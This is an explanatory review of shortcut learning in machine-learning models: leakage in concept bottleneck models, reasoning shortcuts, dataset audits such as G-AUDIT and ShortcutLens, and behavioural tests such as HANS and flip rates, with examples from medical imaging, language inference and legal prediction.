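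The doctor has supplied a medical reason that was not in the heatmap. Brandon Hill, a co-author of the knee study, told Ocean State Media that this is the core problem. When a model finds an association in a medical image, he said, people presume it comes from the patient's physiology. Von Osten made a similar mistake when he took correct answers from his horse, Hans, as evidence that Hans could calculate.

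A model may also follow different rules for different inputs, in which case a correct explanation of some decisions does not apply to the rest. Ghosh and colleagues designed their method around this possibility. They used six sets of rules, each for a different part of the data, to cover about 90% of one network's decisions on a dataset of 200 bird species.

### Concept bottleneck models

Some researchers try to avoid these problems by building models whose intermediate steps people can read. In a concept bottleneck model, one network $g$ turns the input $x$ into scores for named concepts, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized". A second network $f$ then predicts the label $\hat y$ from the concept representations $\hat c$, which in the simplest version are just the scores:

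$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

Developers train the model on examples that have both concept annotations and labels, and penalise errors in both. A user can then read the scores as reasons for the label. The user can also change the scores, which researchers call an intervention. For example, a radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray can set that concept to "present", and the second network updates the diagnosis.

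This design is only as readable as the scores are honest reports of their concepts, and a score can carry other information. Suppose a model has one concept, "enlarged heart", and produces these scores:

| | Image has a tag | Image has no tag |
|---|---|---|
| Heart is enlarged | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Heart is normal | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If we count scores above 0.5 as "present", the model's "enlarged heart" score is right for every image. But the exact score also shows whether the image has a tag. Images with a tag score 0.9 or 0.2, and images without one score 0.8 or 0.1. A flexible enough second network can use this difference to diagnose disease whenever there is a tag. If the tag matches the true diagnosis in 95% of images, the model will be 95% accurate. A doctor who sees "enlarged heart: 0.9" beside a correct diagnosis will assume that the heart was the reason, even though the network used the tag.

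Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the standard definitions in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Task leakage occurs when the representation $\hat C_i$ of a concept carries more information about the label $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does:

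$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

In the heart example, suppose half the patients have the disease, and an enlarged heart is unrelated to both the disease and the tag. The true concept then carries no information about the diagnosis, while the score carries about 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. Leakage can also occur between concepts, when the representation of one carries extra information about another.

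*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that a leaky score can't be interpreted as the probability that the concept is present. A user would therefore misread 0.9 and 0.8 as two degrees of confidence that the heart is enlarged. One remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the heart example, rounding the scores this way would remove the leak completely.

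Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, can be more accurate but leave more room for leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduces separate measures for leakage about the label and leakage between concepts, and finds both in these models. Concept scores can also depend on shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga cites a 2021 study by Margeloiu and colleagues in which heatmaps showed that a network could predict a concept accurately while relying on features other than the concept's own.

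### Is leakage always harmful?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because real datasets rarely have annotations for every concept that matters. If the annotations leave out "scales", a model restricted to the annotated concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. Letting other information through can make the model much more accurate, and he argues that it need not damage the properties people usually associate with interpretability.

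One experiment compared two models that identified bird species from photographs, using a set of only 22 concepts. The first model had to predict the species from those concepts alone, while the second could also use 500 additional internal values. To make the second model respond to its concepts, the training included an added penalty for wrong labels when the true concept values were supplied.

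| | Concepts only | Concepts plus 500 free values |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| AUC on concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The model with free values also improved more when someone corrected its concepts. He then compared the five internal values with the largest weights for each species. On average, this model and the concepts-only model shared 4.31 of the five, compared with 4.45 for two copies of the concepts-only model with different random seeds. Without the added penalty, the overlap with the concepts-only model was 2.01. Some leaky models did not improve at all when he gave them the correct concepts.

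These results refute the claim that leakage always stops a model from using its concepts properly. They are weaker evidence that a user can understand the model. It was almost 26 points more accurate than the concepts-only model, and the 22 concepts can't explain that gain. The top five weights also show little about the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones, any of which could carry a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga calls worries about shortcuts legitimate but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

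He replies that a partial explanation is still useful, which is fair. He also argues that an incomplete set of concepts can't fully explain any model's predictions, leaky or not, which seems too strong. A model that uses only the 22 concepts may classify birds poorly, but those concepts do explain how it gets from its scores to a label.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Another way to make decisions readable is to combine a neural network with logical rules written by people. The network identifies concepts in the input, and the rules determine the label. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a system can predict the right labels from the wrong concepts, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. This can happen because concept annotations are expensive, so developers usually train these systems on labels alone.

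Their simplest example is a system that adds handwritten digits. Its training set has two examples. A picture of a 4 beside a picture of a 5 has the label 9, and a 3 beside a 2 has the label 5. The network reads each picture separately, and a fixed rule adds the two readings. The network could learn the following:

| Digit in the picture | Correct reading | Learned reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
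| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The system then computes $3+6=9$ for the first example and $1+4=5$ for the second. Both answers are correct even though the system has misread all four digits. If someone asks why the first answer is 9, the system's record of its reasoning shows 3 plus 6. The error appears only when the digits are combined in a new way. For a 2 beside a 4, the system would answer 7 instead of 6.

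The labels do little to rule this out. The readings of 4 and 5 can be any two digits that add up to 9, which allows ten possibilities, and the readings of 3 and 2 can be any two that add up to 5, which allows six. Only one of the 60 combinations is correct. Adding a pair of 2s with the label 4 would fix the readings of 2 and 3 but would still leave ten possibilities for 4 and 5.

In realistic tasks the ambiguity can remain however much data there is. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. In one common design, the probability of a label is the total probability of all the concept combinations that lead to it under the rule. If the network treats the two concepts as independent, this gives

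$$P(\text{stop})=1-(1-p_{\text{ped}})(1-p_{\text{red}})$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out at a green light. A network that gives probabilities of 0.95 for "pedestrian" and 0.05 for "red light" stops with probability 0.9525. A network that swaps the two numbers stops with the same probability, so training on the label does not correct the swap. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) notes that a model can mistake pedestrians for red lights and still classify even an exhaustive training set perfectly.

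The swap can cause errors when the rules change. Suppose an emergency vehicle may pass a red light if no pedestrian is in the road. A system that registers a pedestrian only as a red light will then drive on with the pedestrian in the road. Engineers might formally prove that the system always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active, but the proof would not protect pedestrians if the concept does not detect them.

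*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, labels alone can't identify the correct concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. For example, if the only rule is that certain pairs of digits must add up to 3, replacing every digit $d$ with $3-d$ leaves all the sums correct. Annotating some concepts can break the symmetry. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) instead proposes a design based on prototypes, which are representative examples of the concepts. Marconato and colleagues consider finding effective remedies that need little annotation an open problem.

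Unlike dataset shortcuts, reasoning shortcuts can remain even after every spurious correlation is removed from the training images. The car is right to stop for the pedestrian in the road, which is a core feature, but the system labels the pedestrian as the wrong concept. Its explanation for stopping would still be false after the data was cleaned.

### Can a shortcut make a model easier to understand?

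One can reasonably argue that shortcuts make a model easier to interpret. The tag model diagnoses disease if there is a tag, and anyone who knows this rule can predict its every answer. A model that interprets the lungs themselves may combine thousands of faint patterns that nobody can describe. The argument also fits Marty and colleagues' account of training, in which a model often learns a shortcut instead of the core rule because the shortcut takes fewer bits to describe.

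Physicists have a similar worry about networks that do solve the intended problem. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review excerpt from a forthcoming book by Grace Huckins. In the excerpt, Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, predicts that computers will probably soon produce physics solutions that physicists can't understand. A model's answers can therefore be very well founded even when the model is very hard to interpret.

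Shortcuts need not make a model more complicated, but people can misunderstand even a model that follows a very simple rule. They expect a diagnosis to be based on the lungs, so they misread a model that relies on a tag until someone discovers the tag. After that, they understand the model but no longer have a reason to trust its answers.

A rule that is simple for a network may still be hard for a person to put into words. The diffraction network used texture and pixel noise, which are much harder to describe than a tag. In the photoacoustic study, correcting for the known device flaws did not stop the network from telling the machines apart. Explaining that network's decisions would require describing traces that the researchers had not fully identified.

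Some opaque solutions are also worth the effort of understanding. Newsroom America describes a study in which Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters learn concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, by solving puzzles. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas behind the system's moves, though it was hard to judge how completely. Doctors might similarly learn something about disease from a model that interprets lungs well, but they could learn only how the hospital uses its tags from the tag model.

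## Can shortcuts be found in a dataset before a model is trained?

Developers can find many potential shortcuts by auditing a dataset before they train their model. They look for features that predict the label and that a model could detect, then decide which are irrelevant to the task. An audit mainly helps with reliability, because it identifies correlations that may not hold in other data. It can't explain a model's decisions, because it takes place before the model exists. Some audits involve training small models, but only to measure the data.

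### How much an attribute reveals about the label

The simplest audits start from attributes, meaning recorded properties of each example, such as the hospital an X-ray came from or the patient's age. An auditor can then calculate the mutual information between an attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$I(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(Y\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute. In the example of 1,000 X-rays, half the patients have the disease, so the label starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The hospital tag agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of images, which gives

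$$I(\text{tag};Y)=1+0.95\log_2 0.95+0.05\log_2 0.05\approx 0.71$$

The visible signs of disease agree with the diagnosis in 85% of images, and the same calculation gives about 0.39 bits. An auditor could not tell from these two numbers alone which feature was the shortcut.

Raw mutual information favours attributes with many different values. A patient number that is different for every image identifies every label exactly, so it scores the full bit even though it would be useless for new patients. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, correct for this with adjusted mutual information:

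$$\text{AMI}(A,Y)=\frac{I(A;Y)-\mathbb{E}[I(A;Y)]}{\max\{H(A),H(Y)\}-\mathbb{E}[I(A;Y)]}$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[I(A;Y)]$ is the average score when the attribute's values are shuffled. Shuffled patient numbers also score a full bit, so their numerator is zero. The tag keeps its score of about 0.71 because a shuffled tag scores almost zero.

### Can a model detect the attribute?

An attribute that predicts the label can't become a shortcut for an image model if it leaves no trace in the images. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) therefore measure both the utility and the detectability of each attribute. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, adjusted for chance. Detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the input alone. Their method, G-AUDIT, comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US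 Food and Drug Administration and has since appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

Detectability is measured by splitting the dataset into several parts, training a network on all but one part to predict the attribute $A$, and applying it to the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every example a prediction $\hat A$ from a network that did not train on it. Detectability is the mutual information between $A$ and $\hat A$.

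This score can be misleading when the attribute correlates with the label. Suppose hospital records show which patients arrived by ambulance, and arrival by ambulance matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients. Nothing in the X-ray shows the ambulance. A network that reads the signs of disease with 85% accuracy will still get the arrival right for

$$0.90\times 0.85+0.10\times 0.15=78\%$$

of patients. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, the predecessor of G-AUDIT, demonstrated the problem on photographs of skin lesions. They invented an artefact, left the images unchanged, and recorded the artefact as present more often for malignant lesions. When the correlation was reasonably strong, networks predicted this non-existent artefact well above chance. The remedy in *Data AUDIT* is to measure the information that remains once the label is fixed:

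$$I(\hat A;A\mid Y)=H(\hat A\mid Y)-H(\hat A\mid A,Y)$$

Among diseased patients alone, the signs of disease don't help predict who came by ambulance, as long as those who did look the same on the X-ray as the rest, so the score is zero. In the test with the invented artefact, all the confidence intervals included zero.

G-AUDIT instead trains a separate network for each value of the label and pools the predictions. This could reintroduce some of the problem, because a network trained only on diseased patients could always predict "ambulance", one trained only on healthy patients could always predict "no ambulance", and the pooled predictions would be 90% correct. But the information gained this way can't exceed the attribute's utility, so it matters little when utility is low.

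Fixing the label makes sense when the condition affects the data, as a disease affects an X-ray. It can create false links when the label results from the inputs, such as death predicted from hospital measurements. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of wounds and disease, either of which can kill a patient. Even if the two are unrelated, patients who died without wounds are more likely to have had a disease. Among patients who died, a network could therefore seem to detect wounds from signs of disease. G-AUDIT does not fix the label in such cases.

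Pavlak and colleagues tested the method by adding artefacts such as image compression to skin photographs, with different degrees of correlation with malignancy. It correctly flagged 32 of 36 combinations as visible. The other four involved light compression, which had almost no effect on the models' accuracy. The method also flagged random noise so faint that a network detected it with an AUC of only 0.71. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger losses when the researchers reversed the correlation. This is good evidence that the utility and detectability scores measure something relevant, though the researchers knew which artefacts to look for because they had added them.

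An attribute must have both detectability and utility to be a danger. The machine traces in Bender and colleagues' photoacoustic images were highly detectable, but they did little harm when health status was unrelated to the machine, because their utility was then zero.

### How much utility is dangerous?

There is no fixed level of utility above which a shortcut becomes dangerous. In Zech and colleagues' most unbalanced set of X-rays, the pneumonia rate was 9.9% at one hospital and 0.1% at the other, so the hospital carries only about 0.05 bits of information about the diagnosis. That is far less than the tag's 0.71 bits, but pneumonia is so rare in this set that no feature could carry more than 0.29 bits. The network trained on this set still scored lower in Indiana than the one trained on balanced data.

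G-AUDIT therefore ranks the attributes within a dataset and avoids a fixed threshold. Drenkow and colleagues also offer an optional calibration, which translates utility into a possible loss of performance:

1. Create an artificial attribute with the same values as the label, and reverse some of its entries to give it the desired utility.
2. Add a plain marker to the inputs to show the attribute, such as a watermark on an image or an extra word in a text.
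3. Train a model for the real task on this data.
4. Test it once on data with the same link between marker and label, and once on data where the marker always points to the wrong label.

The difference in AUC between the two tests is the estimated worst-case loss at that level of utility. Developers can repeat the procedure at several levels and look up the loss for each real attribute. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the attribute is as easy to detect as a watermark and that its link with the label reverses completely.

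### Skin lesions, health records and intensive care

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images. The task was to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones. They excluded images with missing attribute values.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
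| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three most worrying attributes describe the images, not the patients. Height and width can reveal which camera or clinic produced an image, and networks could still detect the original dimensions after the researchers had resized every image to the same size. ICT&health gives the example of two skin clinics that use different cameras. If one mainly treats patients at high risk of cancer and the other is a general practice, camera quality will predict cancer.

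The estimated worst-case loss for the top attributes was about 0.2 in AUC. In a balanced dataset, a yes-or-no attribute with a utility of 0.05 would agree with the label in only about 63% of cases, so even a weak link could cause a substantial loss if it reversed. The zero for skin colour means only that it did not predict malignancy in these images, and a model could still do badly on dark skin if it had seen few examples of it.

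An audit can rank only the attributes that someone has recorded. The ISIC 2019 audit had no column for rulers, which doctors often place beside a lesion, so it could not rank them. Pavlak and colleagues had ruler records for an older collection, HAM10000. They ranked the source of the data as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and surgical ink. They left age, sex and location on the body out of the ranking because doctors consider them relevant to a diagnosis.

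The health-record audit covered 5,201 passages in which doctors may have used stigmatising language. A model uses the ten words on either side of a term such as "claims" to predict whether the writer is casting doubt on a patient or just mentioning an insurance claim. For passages on patients' compliance and on their appearance or demeanour, the clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that learned to recognise the specialty could therefore treat these groups differently without using race or sex directly.

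The third dataset held 34,386 records of intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict which patients would die. These records are tables, so a potential shortcut may already be a column in the model's input. Highly detectable attributes included a missing temperature reading, the use of a ventilator and drugs such as dopamine. Drenkow and colleagues estimated that some of the attributes could lower an average model's AUC by as much as 0.2.

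Experts could reasonably disagree about which of these are shortcuts. A ventilator indicates how ill the patient is, but also what doctors have already decided to do. A missing temperature may mean that staff were busy with an emergency, or only that one ward keeps poorer records. G-AUDIT can't resolve such disagreements, and Drenkow and colleagues say judging high-risk attributes still requires domain expertise.

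Audits can also raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* runs many detection methods on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network produces from images. In artificial data with no shortcut, three of twelve methods detected one. Requiring detection by at least seven methods removed the false alarms, but would have missed a weak shortcut that only five methods detected.

### Encrypted network traffic

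Internet traffic is easier to audit in one respect, because each packet carries dozens of header fields that software can extract. Wang and colleagues audited 19 public datasets for classifying encrypted traffic, for example to identify the app that sent it or detect malware. Encryption hides the content, so models rely on headers, timing and similar clues. Their system, BiasSeeker, calculates the adjusted mutual information between each field and the label, and experts then examine the highest-scoring fields.

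Network addresses and port numbers ranked near the top in all the tasks. They often reflect which computers the researchers used to collect the data. Timestamps and sequence numbers can also identify a recording session, because their starting values are arbitrary and their leading digits stay much the same throughout the session. Replacing each value with its difference from the previous one removes much of this information but keeps useful facts, such as the time between packets.

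Wang and colleagues also checked whether some fields were stable by comparing traffic from the same apps on a fast network and on a slow, unreliable one. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence was 2.36 for the TCP window size, the amount of data a computer is ready to receive, and 0.06 for the length of the TCP data. A model that identified apps by window size might therefore fail on a different connection. This check can find unstable fields that mutual information within one dataset can't, but it requires data from a second environment.

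When the researchers blanked out addresses and ports in six datasets, the accuracy of a specialised traffic model fell by 1.4 to 10.3 percentage points. Blanking out server names raised the same model's accuracy in three of the six datasets, although the researchers say that this also consistently lowered accuracy. A model may not depend on a feature that is strongly associated with the label, especially if other features carry the same information, so the trained model has to be tested to find out whether it does.

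Wang and colleagues argue that any shortcut feature must share information with the label, so ranking features by mutual information should find it. That is true of a feature a model uses by itself, but not of features it uses in combination. Suppose two hospitals of the same size each have as many diseased patients as healthy ones, and one tags only its diseased patients while the other tags only its healthy ones. Neither the tag nor the hospital alone carries any information about the diagnosis, but together they determine it. An audit that scored one attribute at a time would miss this shortcut.

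The same field can be a shortcut in one task and a core feature in another. Wang and colleagues note that a server name may be a sound way to identify an app but a fragile way to detect malware, because malware makers can change it. They advise against removing such fields automatically.

### Hiding part of the input

Researchers can test for shortcuts without a list of attributes by hiding the part of the input that the task requires. If a model can still predict the label, the rest of the input must contain clues that the model should not need. With the tagged X-rays, developers could black out the lungs and train a model on what remained, and it would be 95% accurate from the tag alone.

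The best-known case is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In one example from SNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, the premise describes a woman talking to two men on a loading dock, and the hypothesis is that at least three people are there. Judging how the two are related requires reading both sentences.

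Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It used only words and pairs of neighbouring words, yet it performed well on SNLI and a similar dataset, MultiNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a model given only the hypothesis on ten datasets. On six of them, it did significantly better than always giving the most common label. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports 69% accuracy for such a model on SNLI, where guessing among the three labels would score about 33%.

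The clues come from how people wrote the sentences. *HypoNLI* (2020) explains that the annotators received a premise and a label and had to write a hypothesis to match. Someone who has to write many contradictions may negate the premise each time, which makes "not" a clue to the label. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts.

A high score on partial input proves that the dataset contains clues, but not what they are or whether a model with the full input relies on them. A low score is even harder to interpret. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* tested new ways of collecting sentence pairs, and hypothesis-only models did worse on the new data than on data collected in the usual way. The paper warns that the new data may just have been of lower quality, and that the training sets were small. A model can miss a clue if it has too few examples to learn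 it.

Some shortcuts require both parts of the input. Suppose hypotheses that follow from their premises usually repeat many of the same words. A model that sees only the hypothesis can't detect the repetition and might do no better than guessing, while a model that sees both sentences could predict the label by counting shared words, without understanding either sentence.

A partial-input score is more informative when compared with the full-input score. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a dataset collected over three rounds to be difficult for models. A language model trained on it scored 43.3% and 43.0% on the test sets from the last two rounds. A hypothesis-only version scored 42.6% and 41.5%, so seeing the premise added less than two points. The paper attributes this to the tests being too hard for the models of the time, which is plausible because the same training data produced a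 model with about 86% accuracy on MultiNLI. But the hypothesis-only scores were well above the one-third expected from guessing, which suggests that the hypotheses still contained some clues.

### Searching for suspicious words

To find out which words are responsible, dataset creators can search for patterns that usually occur with one label. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ShortcutLens*, present a visual tool for doing this. A pattern is a word or word type, such as a noun, or two of these at a set distance from each other. The tool lists every pattern in the text and calculates two numbers. Coverage is the number of examples that match the pattern, and productivity is the share of those examples that have the most common label among them:

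$$\text{productivity}(p)=\max_y P(Y=y\mid p\text{ matches})$$

Treated as a pattern, the hospital tag has a coverage of 500 images and a productivity of 95%. The tool keeps only patterns above a minimum on both measures and groups those with similar words. The minimum coverage is important because a search through so many patterns will turn up coincidences. With two equally common labels, five unrelated examples will all share a label by chance one time in 16.

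Jin and colleagues developed the tool with the creators of SpaCE2021, a Chinese test of spatial reasoning. The creators had replaced words in sentences from novels and other texts (for example, "inside" with "outside") and asked annotators whether the results made sense. Nine models averaged 69% on the test set, where always answering "false" would score 54%. With a minimum coverage of 100 and a minimum productivity of 75%, the tool found five patterns. One was a noun followed by "left", which matched 143 sentences and had a productivity of 87%. The models were 96% accurate on the test sentences that matched this pattern.

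Another of the five patterns, a number followed by "in", had no obvious connection to the task. When one of the creators looked at the test sentences that matched it, he found that they had the same wording around the pattern, which reminded him that many sentences in the dataset were altered copies of the same original. If most copies of a sentence have the same label, almost any phrase in it can become a clue to that label. He concluded that the labels should be balanced within each group of copies, a fix that a score alone would not have led him to.

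Eight other specialists in language datasets tried the tool and said it helped them explore shortcuts. This is weak evidence of how well it works, since they explored SpaCE2021 after watching a demonstration on the same dataset. The tool also can't find clues that depend on a missing word or on how often a word occurs. It would probably have missed the difference in article length in Haroon's Urdu news collection, because length is not a pattern of one or two words.

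Developers shouldn't always delete every example that matches a suspicious pattern, because Jin and colleagues warn that deletion can introduce other shortcuts. Removing all 500 tagged images from the X-ray dataset, for example, would leave images from 475 healthy patients and 25 diseased ones, so a model could be 95% accurate by calling everyone healthy.

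## Which tests of a model's behaviour reveal reliance on a shortcut?

A dataset audit can find features that predict the label, but only testing the trained model can show whether it uses them. Most tests compare the model's answers on inputs where the shortcut feature and the core features no longer predict the same label. Testers usually need only the model's inputs and outputs, though some methods also require retraining the model or monitoring its training. The tests differ mainly in how much the tester must already know about the shortcut.

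### Test sets matched for a known shortcut

If the test data record the suspected feature, testers can choose a subset in which it no longer predicts the label. In the dataset of 1,000 X-rays, they could take 25 images from each of the four groups defined by diagnosis and hospital tag. The tag does not predict the diagnosis in this matched set of 100. A model that relies on the tag scores 50% on it, while a model that relies on the visible signs of disease still scores about 85%. With only 100 images, though, the margin of error on that 85% is about seven percentage points either way.

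*Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) ran this test on a model trained with 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. Models using the same image features could identify the scanner perfectly, and could often tell whether a doctor had marked the scan as a priority (AUC 0.79). The fracture model reached an AUC of 0.78. The researchers then compared the 207 test images showing a fracture with different sets of images without one.

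| How the researchers chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched for all patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched for patient and hospital variables, including the scanner | 0.52 |

When everything was matched, the model did no better than guessing. Matching for age and sex alone, which is all that many public datasets allow, would not have revealed the problem.

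This is strong evidence that the model was not detecting fractures, but it doesn't show that other networks can't. Badgeley and colleagues had shrunk the images to 299 pixels square and reduced each one to ten numbers, which may have removed the visible signs of a fracture. They also tested a model built by William Gale and colleagues that first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept far more detail. Its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, though its dataset had fewer variables to match on.

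The matched test gives little information about which variable the model used. It also can't separate shortcuts from relevant evidence, since some patient variables, such as a recent fall, are good reasons to suspect a fracture. But a doctor needs to know whether the model's score already reflects them. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who treats the score and the patient's details as independent evidence. The combination reached an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together. This small loss comes directly from misunderstanding what the score is based on.

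Testers can also split a test set by whether the shortcut is present. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict whether a worker's claim at the UK Employment Tribunal won, lost or ended in some other way. The models received summaries of the written decision, where a phrase such as "claimant failed to" can give away the result, whereas a useful forecast would draw on what people know before the hearing. Legal experts found giveaways in 289 of the 1,128 test claims. All but one of the standard classifiers scored higher on these claims than on the rest. The exception used only single words, so it could not recognise whole phrases.

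Claims with revealing summaries may also be easier to judge, so that gap alone doesn't prove that the models rely on giveaways. Removing the giveaways from the same claims is a better test. One model used 5,000 three-word phrases, 200 of which a language model had flagged as giveaways. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each of the three outcomes, then averages those scores. A perfect score is 100.

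| Phrases available in training | Phrases available in the test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| All 5,000 | All except the 200 | 60.9 |
| All except the 200 | All except the 200 | 61.6 |
| Only the 200 | Only the 200 | 56.1 |

Using only the 200 phrases, a model outscored legal experts, who saw the same summaries and scored about 51. Yet the full model lost only 1.4 points without those phrases, so other phrases must carry much of the same information. Watson and colleagues conclude that the model can learn useful signals once the giveaway phrases are removed.

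That is plausible, but the remaining phrases could also include giveaways the list missed. The list itself is doubtful. Two legal reviewers agreed with each other on 73% of a sample of 30 phrases, and the language model agreed with one of them, a law professor, on only 53%. One supposed giveaway, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a type of claim, which the worker would know before the hearing.

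### Test sets in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

A model that scores 50% on a matched set may have relied on a shortcut or may be bad at the task. A test made of conflicting examples, in which the shortcut points to the wrong label, can distinguish the two. A model that guesses between two labels will score about 50%, but one that follows the shortcut will score close to zero.

The best-known test of this kind is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built for natural language inference in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models treat a hypothesis as implied by the premise whenever all its words appear in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MultiNLI's training data,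 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it.

HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. The first assumes that a premise implies any run of consecutive words within it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly imply that the actor danced. The second assumes that a premise implies any complete clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly imply that the artist slept. The researchers wrote ten sentence templates for each of the three rules and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. The rules give the right answer for half of the 30,000 pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers used plausible word combinations, and verbs that were common in the training data, so that models would not fail because of odd sentences or unfamiliar grammar.

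All four models tested did well on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another. HANS tests whether models rely on the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the rule gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it gave the wrong one. One of them, Google's language model BERT, scored 0% on pairs that merely swapped the subject and object, but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", so it did not always follow the rule.

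Later models have done better, though unevenly. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports an overall HANS score of 52% for BERT retrained on MultiNLI and 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o without any training on the task. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model.

Overall scores can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 69.6% and 72.2% on HANS after training on 1,000 MultiNLI examples. But both were over 99% accurate when the hypothesis followed from the premise, and only 39.2% and 45.1% accurate when it did not.

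A higher HANS score may also just reflect a different bias. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a formal encoding of each sentence's meaning alongside the text. The model's HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The encoding exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made the model more likely to answer that the hypothesis did not follow.

HANS measures how badly a model fails when word overlap misleads it, but not how often that will happen in use. The models' errors match the suspected rule, and McCoy and colleagues describe the behaviour only as consistent with it. This doesn't establish that the models use that rule, because another rule that gives the same answers on these templates would produce the same scores.

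### Changing only the suspected feature

Testers can get closer to the grounds of a decision by editing an input so that only the suspected feature changes. For an X-ray, they could digitally add a tag or remove one, and run the model on both versions. If $x_i'$ is the edited version of input $x_i$, the flip rate is the share of $n$ inputs for which the model's answer changes:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i')\neq f(x_i)\big]$$

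The flip rate is 100% for the tag model and 0% for the signs model. Since each patient serves as their own comparison, testers don't need correct diagnoses, or healthy and diseased patients who are otherwise alike. The test also supports statements about a single decision, such as "without the tag, the model would have called this patient healthy". Edited images of this kind can serve as explanations.

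The flip rate alone does not predict a model's accuracy at a new hospital, because accuracy also depends on how staff there use tags. The flip rate can also miss weak reliance. If removing a tag lowers the predicted probability of disease from 95% to 60%, the model's answer stays the same. Many researchers therefore measure the change in probability instead.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes how Sturm's "method of irrelevant transformations" applies the same idea to systems that classify music. The method alters recordings in ways that should not matter, such as slightly adjusting the balance of frequencies, and checks whether the system's answers change.

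An edit can mislead if it changes more than the tester intended. Painting over a tag may leave an unnaturally smooth patch, and the model may react to the patch. A sensible control is to paint over an equally large area elsewhere in the image and count how many answers change.

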